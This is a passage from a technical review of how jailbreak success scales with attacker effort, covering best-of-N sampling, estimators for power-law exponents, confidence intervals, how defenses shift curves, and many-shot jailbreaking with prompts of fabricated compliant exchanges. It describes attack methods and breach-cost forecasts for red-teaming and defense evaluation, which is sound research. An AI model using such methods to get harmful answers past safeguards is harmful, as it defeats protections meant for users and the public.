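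The forecasts were consistently too low where the final success rate was high. Hughes and colleagues traced part of this error to requests that had resisted all 1,000 attempts. Their calculation gave those requests a p of zero, as if further attempts could never succeed.

They then gave each of these requests a small random p instead, from a range that ran from the smallest p seen among the broken requests down to about a thirtieth of it. This cut the error from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the forecasts for the Gemini models were now too high. With image inputs, the forecasts were too high by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The range had been tuned on a single text run of GPT-4o mini, and it evidently didn't suit models that were much harder to break. Long-range forecasts depend largely on a guess about the requests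 that haven't broken yet.

### The exponent depends on the attack

Hughes and colleagues also repeated each request up to 500 times without changing the text. Success still rose with the number of attempts, because models choose their words partly at random, but the curve was much shallower than with random changes. At 500 attempts, random changes succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many text requests as plain repetition, depending on the model. When they also set the randomness in the model's word choice to its minimum, the curves for plain repetition were flat for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. A developer who tested only with plain repetition might therefore report an exponent close to zero for a model that was easy to break.

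Adding a second jailbreak can change the exponent too. Hughes and colleagues put a fixed prefix in front of every request and ran best-of-N sampling on the combination. The attack then needed between 17 and 85 times fewer attempts to match its earlier success rate at 6,000. Their published figures include two points on each combined curve, which is enough for a rough exponent:

| Model | Exponent, random changes only | Exponent, with second jailbreak |
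|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The middle column uses the success rates at 100 and 10,000 attempts, so its values differ slightly from the fitted exponents above. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the second jailbreak lowered the intercept and barely changed the exponent. For the two Gemini models, it changed the exponent a lot, in opposite directions. Two points are weak evidence, but they are a reason to doubt that an exponent improved under one attack will stay improved when an attacker adds another.

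### Three estimators

The simplest estimator is the log-log line, the straight-line form of the power law, fitted to the measured success rates. Hughes and colleagues spaced their budgets evenly on the logarithmic scale to keep the many large values of N from dominating the fit, and they dropped the first five points. This method requires no assumptions about individual requests.

The points on the curve aren't independent. Every success within 100 attempts is also a success within 1,000, so neighboring points share most of their data and the fitted line looks cleaner than the evidence justifies. Standard regression software treats the points as independent, so it will report an error that is far too small.

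Schaeffer and colleagues propose a distributional estimator, which starts from the individual requests. If a request has a single-attempt success probability of p, the chance of breaking it within N attempts is 1 - (1 - p)^N. The success rate for the test set is the average of this quantity over all requests, so it depends only on how p varies among them. The estimator has three stages:

1. Choose a family of distributions for p, and fit it to the number of successes on each request.
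2. Use the fitted distribution to calculate ASR@N at any budget.
3. Fit the log-log line to those calculated values and read off the exponent.

It is hard to estimate p for requests on which every attempt failed. After 1,000 failures, p is probably below about 0.1%, but it might be 0.05% or a millionth. Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution so that it puts the right share of requests in the range too small to measure, and let its shape determine how they spread out within that range, rather than guessing a value for each request. They also let the distribution end well below 100%, because on many models even the easiest request had a p of only 1% or 10%.

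On synthetic data with a known exponent, the estimator's relative error was about a tenth of the log-log line's. The line would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computation to match it. The advantage may be smaller on real requests, whose distribution may be less tidy, although the estimator also did well when its assumed distribution was wrong.

With all the available real data, the two estimators agreed closely on mathematics problems and less closely on the jailbreaks from the best-of-N study. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect the jailbreak estimates differed more because those runs stopped at the first success. For such runs, they suggest a different distribution that models the number of failures before a success.

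### The Beta-binomial method

Feng and colleagues take a similar approach with a more specific assumption. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to

p^(α - 1) (1 - p)^(β - 1)

A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero. They choose the α and β that make the recorded success counts most probable, which means maximizing

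Σ_i log B(c_i + α, n - c_i + β) - K log B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. This takes account of the luck in each count, so 1 success in 10 attempts isn't treated as firm evidence that p is 10%. For large N, the success rate is then approximately

ASR@N ≈ 1 - [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(-α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The share of requests that remain unbroken shrinks as N^(-α), so a larger α is worse for the defender. (One passage in the study associates a small α with fast-growing risk, but the formula implies the opposite.)

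The version that worked best in most of their tests uses the success rate already measured at n attempts and takes only α from the fit:

ASR@N ≈ 1 - (1 - ASR@n) (n/N)^α

Suppose an attack has broken 75% of requests after 100 attempts, and α is 0.37. At 1,000 attempts, the unbroken share should fall from 25% to 25% × 0.1^0.37, or 10.7%, so the predicted success rate is 89.3%. These numbers are close to those for the random-changes attack on GPT-4.1-mini, where the measured rate was 92.6%.

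Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests, drew 100 of them at random, and used that sample to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for their baseline. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, and the worst missed by 6 points.

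The comparison with the baseline is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline is the obvious method described at the start of this section, which treats a request with no successes as unbreakable. The log-log line is a stronger baseline. Feng and colleagues also tested it and found it less accurate than their preferred version, but the 12.04 doesn't refer to the log-log line. Three of the 12 success rates were also above 99%, where a good prediction is easy.

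The Beta distribution doesn't always fit. By the study's statistical tests, it was acceptable for nine of the 12 combinations, marginal for one and wrong for two. The problem cases tended to have too many requests that almost always or almost never worked. If some requests can't be broken, the formula can include them as a separate group, and the curve then levels off below 100%.

The values of α varied widely even for one model. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with the same judge, α was 0.16 for a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, 0.37 for random changes and 0.99 for a model trained to rewrite requests. (The judge matters too. For random changes on a Llama model, α was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with another.)

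These values explain why random changes overtook the suffix attack on GPT-4.1-mini by the fifteenth attempt. The fitted distributions imply that the suffix attack succeeds on about 27% of requests at the first attempt and random changes on about 15%. But random changes have the larger α, and the fitted curves cross at around ten attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the measured success rates were 75% for the suffix attack and 93% for random changes. A researcher could have predicted this reversal from a modest number of attempts, but not from the single-attempt rates.

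The exponents α and b are interchangeable only when the success rate is close to 100%, because -log(ASR@N) is nearly equal to the unbroken share only in that range. For example, between 100 and 10,000 attempts on Gemini 1.5 Pro, -log(ASR@N) fell with an exponent of 0.25, while the unbroken share fell with an exponent of 0.12. A comparison of two defenses should therefore use the same estimator and range of budgets for both.

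### How precise is an exponent?

Hughes and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling the attempts at each request. The error bars therefore reflect luck in those attempts, but not how much the curve would change with a different set of 159 requests. The uncertainty from the choice of requests is usually larger, because a few requests that are very hard to jailbreak can change the far end of the curve.

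Feng and colleagues derive the standard error of α, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of requests, so halving it takes four times as many requests. With 159 requests and many attempts at each, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.036 when α is 0.4 and β is 4. For any α between 0.2 and 0.5, the standard error is roughly 9% of α. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so for an estimated α of 0.40 it runs from about 0.33 to 0.47.

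More attempts at the same requests soon add little precision. In simulations with 159 requests, 50 attempts at each gave almost the same precision as 1,000. With a total of 10,000 attempts, the most precise estimate of α came from making 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests.

This result assumes that the Beta distribution is right, and ten attempts per request are too few to show whether the curve bends at a thousand attempts. On real data, how the attempts were divided among requests mattered less. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the average forecast error was 2.27 points for 40 requests and 2.15 for all 159. With about 800, the best option was 10 attempts at each of 80 requests. A sensible compromise is to use every available request with a moderate number of attempts, then make many more attempts at a random subset to check the curve's shape.

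Feng and colleagues also checked how well a small set of requests predicts the result for a larger one. The average prediction error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. This small increase is reassuring for forecasts of success rates, but less so for forecasts of the cost to breach, which are far more sensitive to errors in the exponent.

To get a confidence interval without relying on a particular distribution, a researcher can use a bootstrap, which imitates new experiments by resampling the old one:

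1. Draw K requests at random from the K in the test set, allowing repeats.
2. For each request drawn, redraw its n attempts from the recorded ones, again allowing repeats.
3. Refit the exponent.
4. Do this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models, use the same draw of requests for both, and record the difference between their exponents each time.

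### Do two exponents differ?

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had exponents of 0.395 and 0.312, each measured on 159 requests. Using the 9% rule as a rough guide, the calculation is:

Standard error for GPT-4o: 0.09 × 0.395 = 0.036

Standard error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.09 × 0.312 = 0.028

Difference: 0.395 - 0.312 = 0.083

Standard error of the difference: √(0.036² + 0.028²) = 0.046

95% confidence interval: 0.083 ± 1.96 × 0.046, or -0.007 to 0.173

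The interval just includes zero, so by this calculation the two exponents might be equal. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 9% rule assumes full counts of successes and the Beta-binomial method, while these exponents come from lines fitted to runs that stopped at the first success.

The difference would still matter a great deal if it were real. According to the fitted curves, reaching a 90% success rate takes about 7,800 attempts per request on GPT-4o and 71,000 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Nearly all of this ninefold difference comes from the exponent, yet 159 requests can be too few to detect it with confidence.

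The calculation treats the two estimates as independent, which wastes information because both models were tested on the same requests. If the test set contains many requests that resist attack, both exponents will shift together and the difference between them will change less. If the correlation between the two estimates is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.033 and the interval becomes 0.019 to 0.147, which excludes zero.

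Pairing the requests probably helps, because Hughes and colleagues found that models largely agree on which requests are hard. The rank correlation between two models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, but it was only 0.3 to 0.5 between the circuit-broken model and the others, so pairing may help less when comparing mechanism-targeting training with other strategies.

More requests make a change in the exponent easier to detect. Without pairing, and with the Beta-binomial standard errors, a study needs about 250 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.40 to 0.30, and about 1,150 for a fall from 0.40 to 0.35. A claim that a kind of training "leaves the exponent unchanged" therefore means little without a confidence interval, because a study with 159 requests may have been too small to detect the change.

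None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. Two models trained by the same method from different random starting points might have different exponents. To support a claim about the method rather than one particular model, the researcher has to train several models with each method and compare the groups.

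## What sets the exponent under repeated sampling

It is tempting to read the exponent b as a measure of how well a model holds up against a persistent attacker. Under repeated sampling it measures something narrower: how quickly the test set runs out of harder and harder requests. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this for an attacker who makes independent attempts and learns nothing from failing. (Exponents for many-shot attacks measure something else, the effect of a longer prompt on a single answer.)

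### From one request to the average

If a single attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that N attempts all fail is (1 - p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. When p is 1%, 100 attempts all fail 37% of the time, and 1,000 attempts all fail about 0.004% of the time. A power law falls far more slowly. With an exponent b of 0.3, making ten times as many attempts only halves -log(ASR@N).

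Schaeffer and colleagues checked the exponential prediction on data from the best-of-N study and found that it held for each request. (The attempts weren't strictly independent, partly because Hughes and colleagues sent them in batches of 60, but Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a minor correction.)

The average share of requests that remain unbroken can fall slowly, as a power law, even when each request's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts. For example, a test set might have a p of 10% for half of its requests, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth, and so on. A few dozen attempts break nearly all of the first half, a few hundred break the next quarter, and a few thousand break the next eighth. Every tenfold increase in the budget therefore halves the share of requests that remain unbroken, which is a power law with an exponent of log10(2),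 or about 0.30.

### The theorem

After N attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the requests whose p is far above 1/N and almost certainly hasn't broken those whose p is far below it. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of requests with p below about 1/N. If the share with p below x shrinks as x^b, the unbroken share shrinks as N^(-b).

Schaeffer and colleagues state this in terms of the density of p, which is the rate at which that share grows with x. Suppose that near zero the density is C p^(b-1), for some constant C. When p is small, (1 - p)^N is close to e^(-pN), and averaging over the requests gives

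∫ C p^(b-1) e^(-pN) dp = C Γ(b) N^(-b)

where Γ is the gamma function. (Substituting u = pN brings the N^(-b) out of the integral.) At large N the unbroken share is small and nearly equal to -log(ASR@N), so the curve is a power law with exponent b and with a equal to C Γ(b).

They also proved the converse. Under mild regularity conditions, if the curve follows a power law with exponent b at large N, the density must behave like p^(b-1) near zero.

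The exponent b determines what share of hard requests still count as hard when the cutoff for p is lowered tenfold. At b = 0.3, half as many requests have a p below 0.1% as have a p below 1%, and the number halves again for a p below 0.01%. At b = 1, only a tenth remain at each step. If the exponents fitted to the best-of-N data hold in the tail, the share is 55% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 32% for GPT-4o mini.

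The success rate on the first attempt is the average across requests of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Easy requests dominate this average, since one request with a p of 20% adds as much to it as 200 requests with a p of 0.1%. The exponent depends only on the hard requests, so a defense can improve either measure without improving the other.

Some distributions of p don't produce a power law. If every request has the same p, the average curve is exponential, like the curve for each request. The same happens at large budgets if p is spread evenly between 1% and 5%, because no request has a p close to zero. Spreading p evenly between 0 and 5% gives a power law with an exponent of 1.

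This explains why the attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, rose faster than any power law in the best-of-N study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts, so there was no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the average down. Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94%, not 100%, probably because their human reviewers rejected some answers that the automated judge had flagged.

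The explanation has a gap. A test set of 159 requests always contains a hardest one, and a large enough budget will break that request unless its p is zero. The missing tail might therefore reappear in a larger test set.

Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why real requests would have a density like p^(b-1). People who build benchmarks may aim for a spread of difficulty, and researchers may take more interest in a power law than in a less tidy pattern. If the first conjecture is right, the exponent depends partly on who chose the requests. Feng and colleagues similarly warn that their fitted values describe one test set under one attack and aren't universal constants.

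### What a defense can do to the exponent

We can use the theorem to work out how different kinds of defense would change the curve. The results below are derivations, not experimental findings.

Suppose a defense divides every p by 100. The chance that a request survives N attempts changes from about e^(-pN) to about e^(-pN/100), so the defended model after N attempts is where the original was after N/100. The power law becomes

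-log(ASR@N) = a (N/100)^(-b) = a × 100^b × N^(-b)

The exponent stays the same, but the intercept grows by a factor of 100^b, which is about 4 when b is 0.3. An attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to reach any given success rate. For the imaginary starting model with a = 5 and b = 0.3, reaching 50% would take about 72,500 attempts per request instead of 725.

A developer who judged this defense by its exponent would conclude that it achieved nothing, which seems wrong because it makes every attack take 100 times as much compute. The real worry, which Anil and colleagues raised about intercept gains, is that a better attack that multiplies every p by 100 would cancel the defense exactly. The second jailbreak that Hughes and colleagues added to best-of-N sampling roughly multiplied every p by a constant factor on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

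Now suppose the defense turns every p into p^k. With k = 2, a p of 10% becomes 1%, and a p of 0.1% becomes one in a million. A request's new probability is below x if its old probability was below x^(1/k). The share of such requests shrinks as x^(b/k), so the exponent is b/k.

A request that used to take around N attempts now takes around N^k. The intercept hardly changes (for b = 0.3 and k = 2, it rises by 4%), so this is almost exactly the imaginary model with the halved exponent, which took 526,000 attempts to breach at 50%.

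One way to get p² is to make each attempt pass two independent safeguards that each let through a share p of attempts. This works only if the same requests are hard to get past both. If the second safeguard instead stops 99% of attempts whatever the request, p is again divided by 100 and the exponent doesn't change. If the second safeguard has its own power-law tail, but a request's difficulty against it is unrelated to its difficulty against the first, the combined exponent is the smaller of the two. In that case, adding the second safeguard flattens the curve only if its exponent is smaller than the first one's.

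A researcher with estimates of p for each request can tell these cases apart without fitting an attack curve. A plot of log p after the defense against log p before it is a line with a slope of 1 if the defense divides every p by the same number, and a slope of k if it raises every p to the power k.

The exponent can also improve for a much less impressive reason. Suppose a defense fixes 30% of the requests completely, so that no attempt ever works on them, and does nothing for the rest. The success rate is then 70% of what it was, which adds a constant to the left side of the formula:

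-log(ASR@N) = 5 N^(-0.3) - log(0.7) = 5 N^(-0.3) + 0.36

| Attempts per request | Before | After fixing 30% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | 72.9% | 51.1% |
| Exponent between the two budgets | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The exponent drops from 0.30 to 0.19, even though 70% of the requests are exactly as easy to jailbreak as before. At larger budgets, it would approach zero as the curve levels off at 70%. The curve would look nearly the same at these budgets if p for the fixed requests were well below one in 10,000 instead of zero.

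This is a problem for the hypothesis that covering more data lowers the curve while removing a mechanism flattens it. Data-coverage training would reduce the exponent b if it covered a few topics thoroughly and missed the others, and mechanism-targeting training would leave b unchanged if it made every harmful answer 100 times less likely. A smaller b therefore doesn't show which kind of training produced it. It also doesn't show whether a defense makes hard requests much harder or works on only some of the requests, although the estimates of p for each request can.

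### Equal on the first attempt, far apart at the thousandth

The spread of p matters even when its average doesn't change. For example, two models might both give a harmful answer on 2% of first attempts. In the first model, p follows a Beta(2, 98) distribution, so most requests have a p within a few percentage points of 2%. Only 0.04% of requests have a p above 10%, and 0.5% have a p below 0.1%. In the second model, p follows Beta(0.2, 9.8), and those shares are about 5% and 43%.

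Schaeffer and colleagues give an exact formula for the success rate under a Beta distribution:

ASR@N = 1 - [Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)]

For Beta(2, 98), the gamma functions cancel and leave

ASR@N = 1 - (99 × 98) / [(99 + N)(98 + N)]

At N = 1,000 the fraction is 9,702 / 1,206,702, or 0.8%, so the success rate is 99.2%. For Beta(0.2, 9.8) the same calculation needs a computer or a table of gamma functions.

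| Attempts per request | Beta(2, 98) | Beta(0.2, 9.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 38.8% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 60.7% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 75.2% |
| Cost to breach at 50% | 41 | 292 |
| Cost to breach at 90% | 213 | about 940,000 |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these models, and a test with ten barely can. But at a target attack success rate of 90%, breaching one takes over 4,000 times as much compute as breaching the other.

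The uneven model isn't clearly safer, though. Anyone who makes a handful of attempts can break its few very easy requests, and if those happen to be the dangerous ones, its flat curve doesn't make up for that. Biroli describes the same trade-off for defenders, where a wide spread of difficulty makes a model safer against large budgets but leaves some requests easy to break. Neither the exponent nor the success rate measures how much harm each answer could do.

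The example also shows how slowly a curve approaches its final exponent. The theorem gives exponents of 2 and 0.2 for the two models, but b measured between 100 and 1,000 attempts is 1.54 and 0.28. A real experiment covers a limited range of budgets, so its exponent may still differ noticeably from the theorem's value, even if the power law eventually holds.

### Where the straight line ends

Whether it does hold is in dispute. Halder and colleagues propose a more general formula for the unbroken share:

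1 - ASR@N ≈ C N^(-ν) e^(-μN)

The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the formula is a power law, with ν in the role of b. If even the safest request has a 0.1% chance of yielding a harmful answer on each attempt, μ is about 0.001. The exponential factor is then 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. The curve looks like a power law for the first few hundred attempts, after which the remaining requests soon yield harmful answers too.

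When Halder and colleagues injected adversarial text into the prompt, the line bent sharply for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but stayed nearly straight for a stronger GPT model. Their explanation is that a strong attack on a weak model raises p for every request, so even the safest requests are no longer almost perfectly safe.

A toy model from the physics of disordered systems supports this explanation. In it, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the injected text shifts probability toward the unsafe clusters. The model has only two possible tokens, so it shows that the explanation is coherent but doesn't show that language models work this way.

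Biroli argues that the bend may come from the test set instead. The average over a finite set is a sum of a few hundred exponentials. Once the budget is large enough to break the hardest request, that request accounts for nearly all of the remaining failures, and the average decays exponentially, as it does for any single request.

To check this, Biroli attacked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, up to 10,000 times on each of 400 harmful requests, and recalculated the curve for random subsets of the requests. Each subset's curve followed the common curve until the subset's hardest request began to determine its shape, which happened at larger budgets for larger subsets. If the bend came only from the model and the attack, the number of requests should not have affected it.

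Halder and colleagues' formula applies to any finite test set in which every request has some chance of yielding a harmful answer, because one request must be the safest. The two explanations differ mainly on whether the safest request in a much larger test set would still have a p well above zero. Biroli's subsets suggest that it would not, at least for this model. But the experiment used random noise, and Biroli's theory doesn't cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step, the kind Halder and colleagues used to produce their injected text.

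The contrast between weak and strong models doesn't settle the question either. A strong attack on a weak model raises p for the hardest request in the test set, which would bring the bend into the measured range under either explanation. Running the same injected text on several times as many requests would be a better test.

How much a finite test set distorts the curve depends on the exponent. In a set of 159 requests, the hardest would typically have a p of around 0.1% under Beta(2, 98), so the curve would bend after roughly 900 attempts. Under Beta(0.2, 9.8), its p would typically be below one in a trillion, and no experiment would reach the bend. A finite test set therefore mainly distorts the curves of models that are easy to break. For well-defended models with a small b, a bend within 10,000 attempts would need another explanation.

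### A drifting exponent

Biroli's other objection is more basic because it would hold even with an infinite test set. Biroli describes each request by the height of a barrier, -log p, and finds that barrier heights roughly follow a bell curve. That makes p log-normal, and a log-normal density falls faster near zero than any power of p, so the theorem does not give a value for b. The exponent keeps growing roughly in proportion to log N, and more slowly when the barriers vary more.

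On the Qwen model, the exponent of the unbroken share rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without leveling off. Much of this rise is arithmetic and would occur even if the exponent eventually leveled off. At small budgets, the unbroken share is about 1 minus N times the average p, whatever the distribution of p, and its exponent is about N times the average p. An average p near 5% therefore gives an exponent of about 0.1 at 2 attempts. In the Beta(2, 98) example, the exponent would rise from 0.04 at 2 attempts to 1.8 at 1,000, even though it eventually settles at 2.

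Biroli's forecasts are better evidence. Biroli fitted the barrier model to data from up to 100 noisy versions of each request, then predicted the share of requests that would remain unbroken after up to 10,000. The predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2 for both the 3-billion and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The Beta method of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of about 1.7 for the smaller model and 2.0 for the larger.

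For the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. By then, only about 0.1% of requests remained unbroken, less than one request in a set of 400, so the advantage beyond that point matters little in practice. For the larger model, the methods' accuracy diverged within a few hundred attempts, while some requests were still unbroken.

The judge is a weak point. In a human audit of the smaller model's answers, only 14% of those the main judge had flagged as harmful actually were. The exponent still drifted with a stricter judge, and the barrier model still made the better forecasts. These results cover only open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how far the exponents of frontier models drift.

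A single Beta distribution also fits other data badly. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that makes the model assess each request before answering it. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests on three open-weight models. Many requests never yielded a harmful answer, so the researchers fitted a zero-inflated Beta distribution, which treats some requests as having a p of exactly zero and fits a Beta to the rest.

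| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted at 100 attempts | Forecast for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The forecasts for 1,000 attempts are lower than the rates already measured at 100, which is impossible, so Zhang and colleagues drew no conclusions beyond 100 attempts. They attribute the error to using a single Beta distribution, which can't represent data split between requests that succeed on nearly every attempt and a long tail of requests that rarely succeed.

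Their fitting method may partly explain these misses, because it matches summary statistics instead of maximizing the probability of the recorded counts, as Feng and colleagues do. The result for Gemma may also be partly noise, since a repeat of that run gave 8%, close to the fitted value. The miss for Llama is real, since a repeat gave 69%.

If the exponent does drift, dividing every p by 100 also changes the exponent measured at a fixed budget. The defended model still follows the original curve at budgets 100 times as large, but at any given budget it is on an earlier, flatter part of that curve. With the barriers that Biroli fitted to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the exponent of the unbroken share at 1,000 attempts would fall from 0.95 to 0.18. A developer who compared the two models at 1,000 attempts would report a large improvement in the exponent, even though the defense had only made the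 attacker need 100 times as many attempts. Comparing the slopes at equal success rates rather than equal budgets avoids this mistake.

Biroli's fitted barriers also suggest how training changes real models. The average barrier rose from 0.72 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B to 4.40 in the instruction-trained version, and the spread rose from 0.32 to 1.76. Both grew about sixfold, which is consistent with raising every p to the same power k, since that multiplies both by k. Dividing every p by the same number would have raised the average without changing the spread.

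The comparison is rough because Biroli tested the base model on only 100 requests, with the same unreliable judge, and matching distributions don't prove that each request moved in this way. Still, the comparison suggests that ordinary training on examples and preferences can flatten an attack curve without any objective aimed at the model's internal representations.

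## What training on more attack examples does to the curve

Anil and colleagues, the first researchers to judge safety training by its intercept and exponent, found no such flattening. They trained models on increasing amounts of safety data, including examples of the attack they were testing, and the exponent did not fall. But that attack was many-shot jailbreaking, not repeated sampling, and the exponents of the two attacks measure different things.

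### Many-shot jailbreaking and its law

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. The attacker's budget is the number of these exchanges. The attack relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training.

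A few examples have almost no effect, but a few hundred can be enough to get harmful answers. The table shows how often Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, gave harmful answers to four kinds of request.

| Examples in the prompt | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
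| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On HarmBench, prompts with 128 examples got harmful answers from the same model on 31% of requests, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best of the other attacks that didn't need access to the model's weights.

To describe the trend, Anil and colleagues used probabilities instead of success rates. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could calculate how likely it was to give one particular harmful answer without sampling any text. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and averaged it over many requests. It followed a power law:

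E[-log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C n^(-α) + K

C acts as the intercept, α is the exponent, and K is the level that the NLL approaches as the number of examples n grows. A defender wants C and K to be large and α to be small. (In earlier sections, α belonged to the Beta distribution and K was the number of requests.)

Researchers can use the NLL to detect changes even when the attack almost never succeeds, and they don't need a judge to measure it. However, they can only measure it if the developer gives access to the model's probabilities, and it covers just one wording of the harmful answer, though a model could comply using different wording.

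The same kind of law fit the results on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack uses the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If they are right, it may be hard to stop the attack without damaging in-context learning, which users want.

### Why the two exponents differ

Under repeated sampling, each request keeps the same single-attempt success probability p. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the exponent b comes from how p varies between requests. A many-shot attack makes only one attempt, and every added example changes p. A test set with a single request could therefore have a many-shot exponent, even though it could never produce a power law under repeated sampling.

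The best-of-N formula also averages the success probabilities before taking the logarithm, while the many-shot law takes the logarithm for each request and then averages. Suppose the chance of a harmful answer is 50% on one request and one in a million on another. The average success rate is 25%, and its negative logarithm is 1.4. The average of the two negative logarithms is 7.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.07%. The best-of-N average therefore depends mostly on the easy requests, and the many-shot average mostly on the hard ones.

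A defense that flattens one curve may leave the other unchanged, so Biroli's evidence that ordinary training flattens the repeated-sampling curve doesn't contradict Anil and colleagues.

### Training that moved only the intercept

Anil and colleagues first tested whether more of the usual training would solve the problem. They measured the many-shot curve at several points during supervised training and reinforcement learning, both meant to make the model helpful, harmless and honest. As training progressed, the intercept rose, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but the exponent didn't fall.

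Reinforcement learning can also change how random a model's word choice is, which would shift the NLL without making the model any safer. But in a test that varied the randomness setting directly, the effect was small compared with the rise in the intercept.

They then trained on the attack itself. For supervised training, they built prompts with 1 to 10 examples, mixing harmful and benign questions with harmful and benign answers. Whatever the examples showed, the final answer in the training data was always benign. They trained on up to about a billion tokens and tested on attacks with up to 30 examples. Again the intercept rose and the exponent was "largely unaffected". (They give no confidence interval for it, so they may have missed a small change.)

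After the training, adding more examples of benign behavior to the prompt no longer made a benign answer more likely, because the model already gave one by default. Adding harmful examples still made harmful answers more likely, at the same rate as before. This suggests that the training changed the model's default answer but not its tendency to follow a harmful pattern.

Targeted reinforcement learning gave the same result. Anil and colleagues trained a smaller version of Claude 2.0, replacing the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to 10 examples and penalizing harmful answers. The intercept rose but the exponent stayed the same, and varying the share of attack prompts, up to half the mix, made no qualitative difference. K didn't shift noticeably under either kind of training.

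This is the evidence behind their argument that such training only delays the attack. They concede that the delay can still be long enough. If α is 0.3 and K is zero, doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by about 10, as in the earlier breach calculation. An attack that took 200 examples would then take about 2,000, and it would fail if the model's context window, the longest input it accepts, had room for only 1,000.

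But the limit on context length keeps rising, and during 2023 alone the longest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had larger exponents, which shrinks the benefit of a higher intercept. At an exponent α of 0.5, doubling C multiplies the number of examples an attack needs by only four.

Their conclusion that training on data moves only the intercept is limited to the training methods and models they tested. They leave open whether a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would work better. They would count training as a success if it either reduced α or raised K.

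### A Bayesian explanation

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer a reason why safety training might change only the curve's starting point. They treat the model as inferring what kind of text it is reading. In the simplest case, the text is a conversation with an assistant that either complies with harmful requests or refuses them. Safety training makes the compliant assistant unlikely at the start, but each harmful example in the prompt is evidence for it.

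In their formula, the probability of the next harmful example after n of them is

[ρ₁ p₁^(rn+1) + ρ₂ p₂^(rn+1)] / [ρ₁ p₁^(rn) + ρ₂ p₂^(rn)]

ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the starting probabilities, or priors, of the compliant and refusing assistants. p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each would produce such an example, and r measures how efficiently the model learns from examples. The odds in favor of the compliant assistant begin at ρ₁/ρ₂, and each example multiplies them by (p₁/p₂)^r.

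Suppose each example doubles the odds that the model acts as the compliant assistant. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, about 10 examples make them even. If further safety training lowers the starting odds to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs about 20. A request without examples is then about a thousand times less likely to get a response from the compliant assistant, but the attacker needs only 10 more examples. This is worse for the defender than the power law, where a higher intercept multiplies the number of examples needed instead of adding to it.

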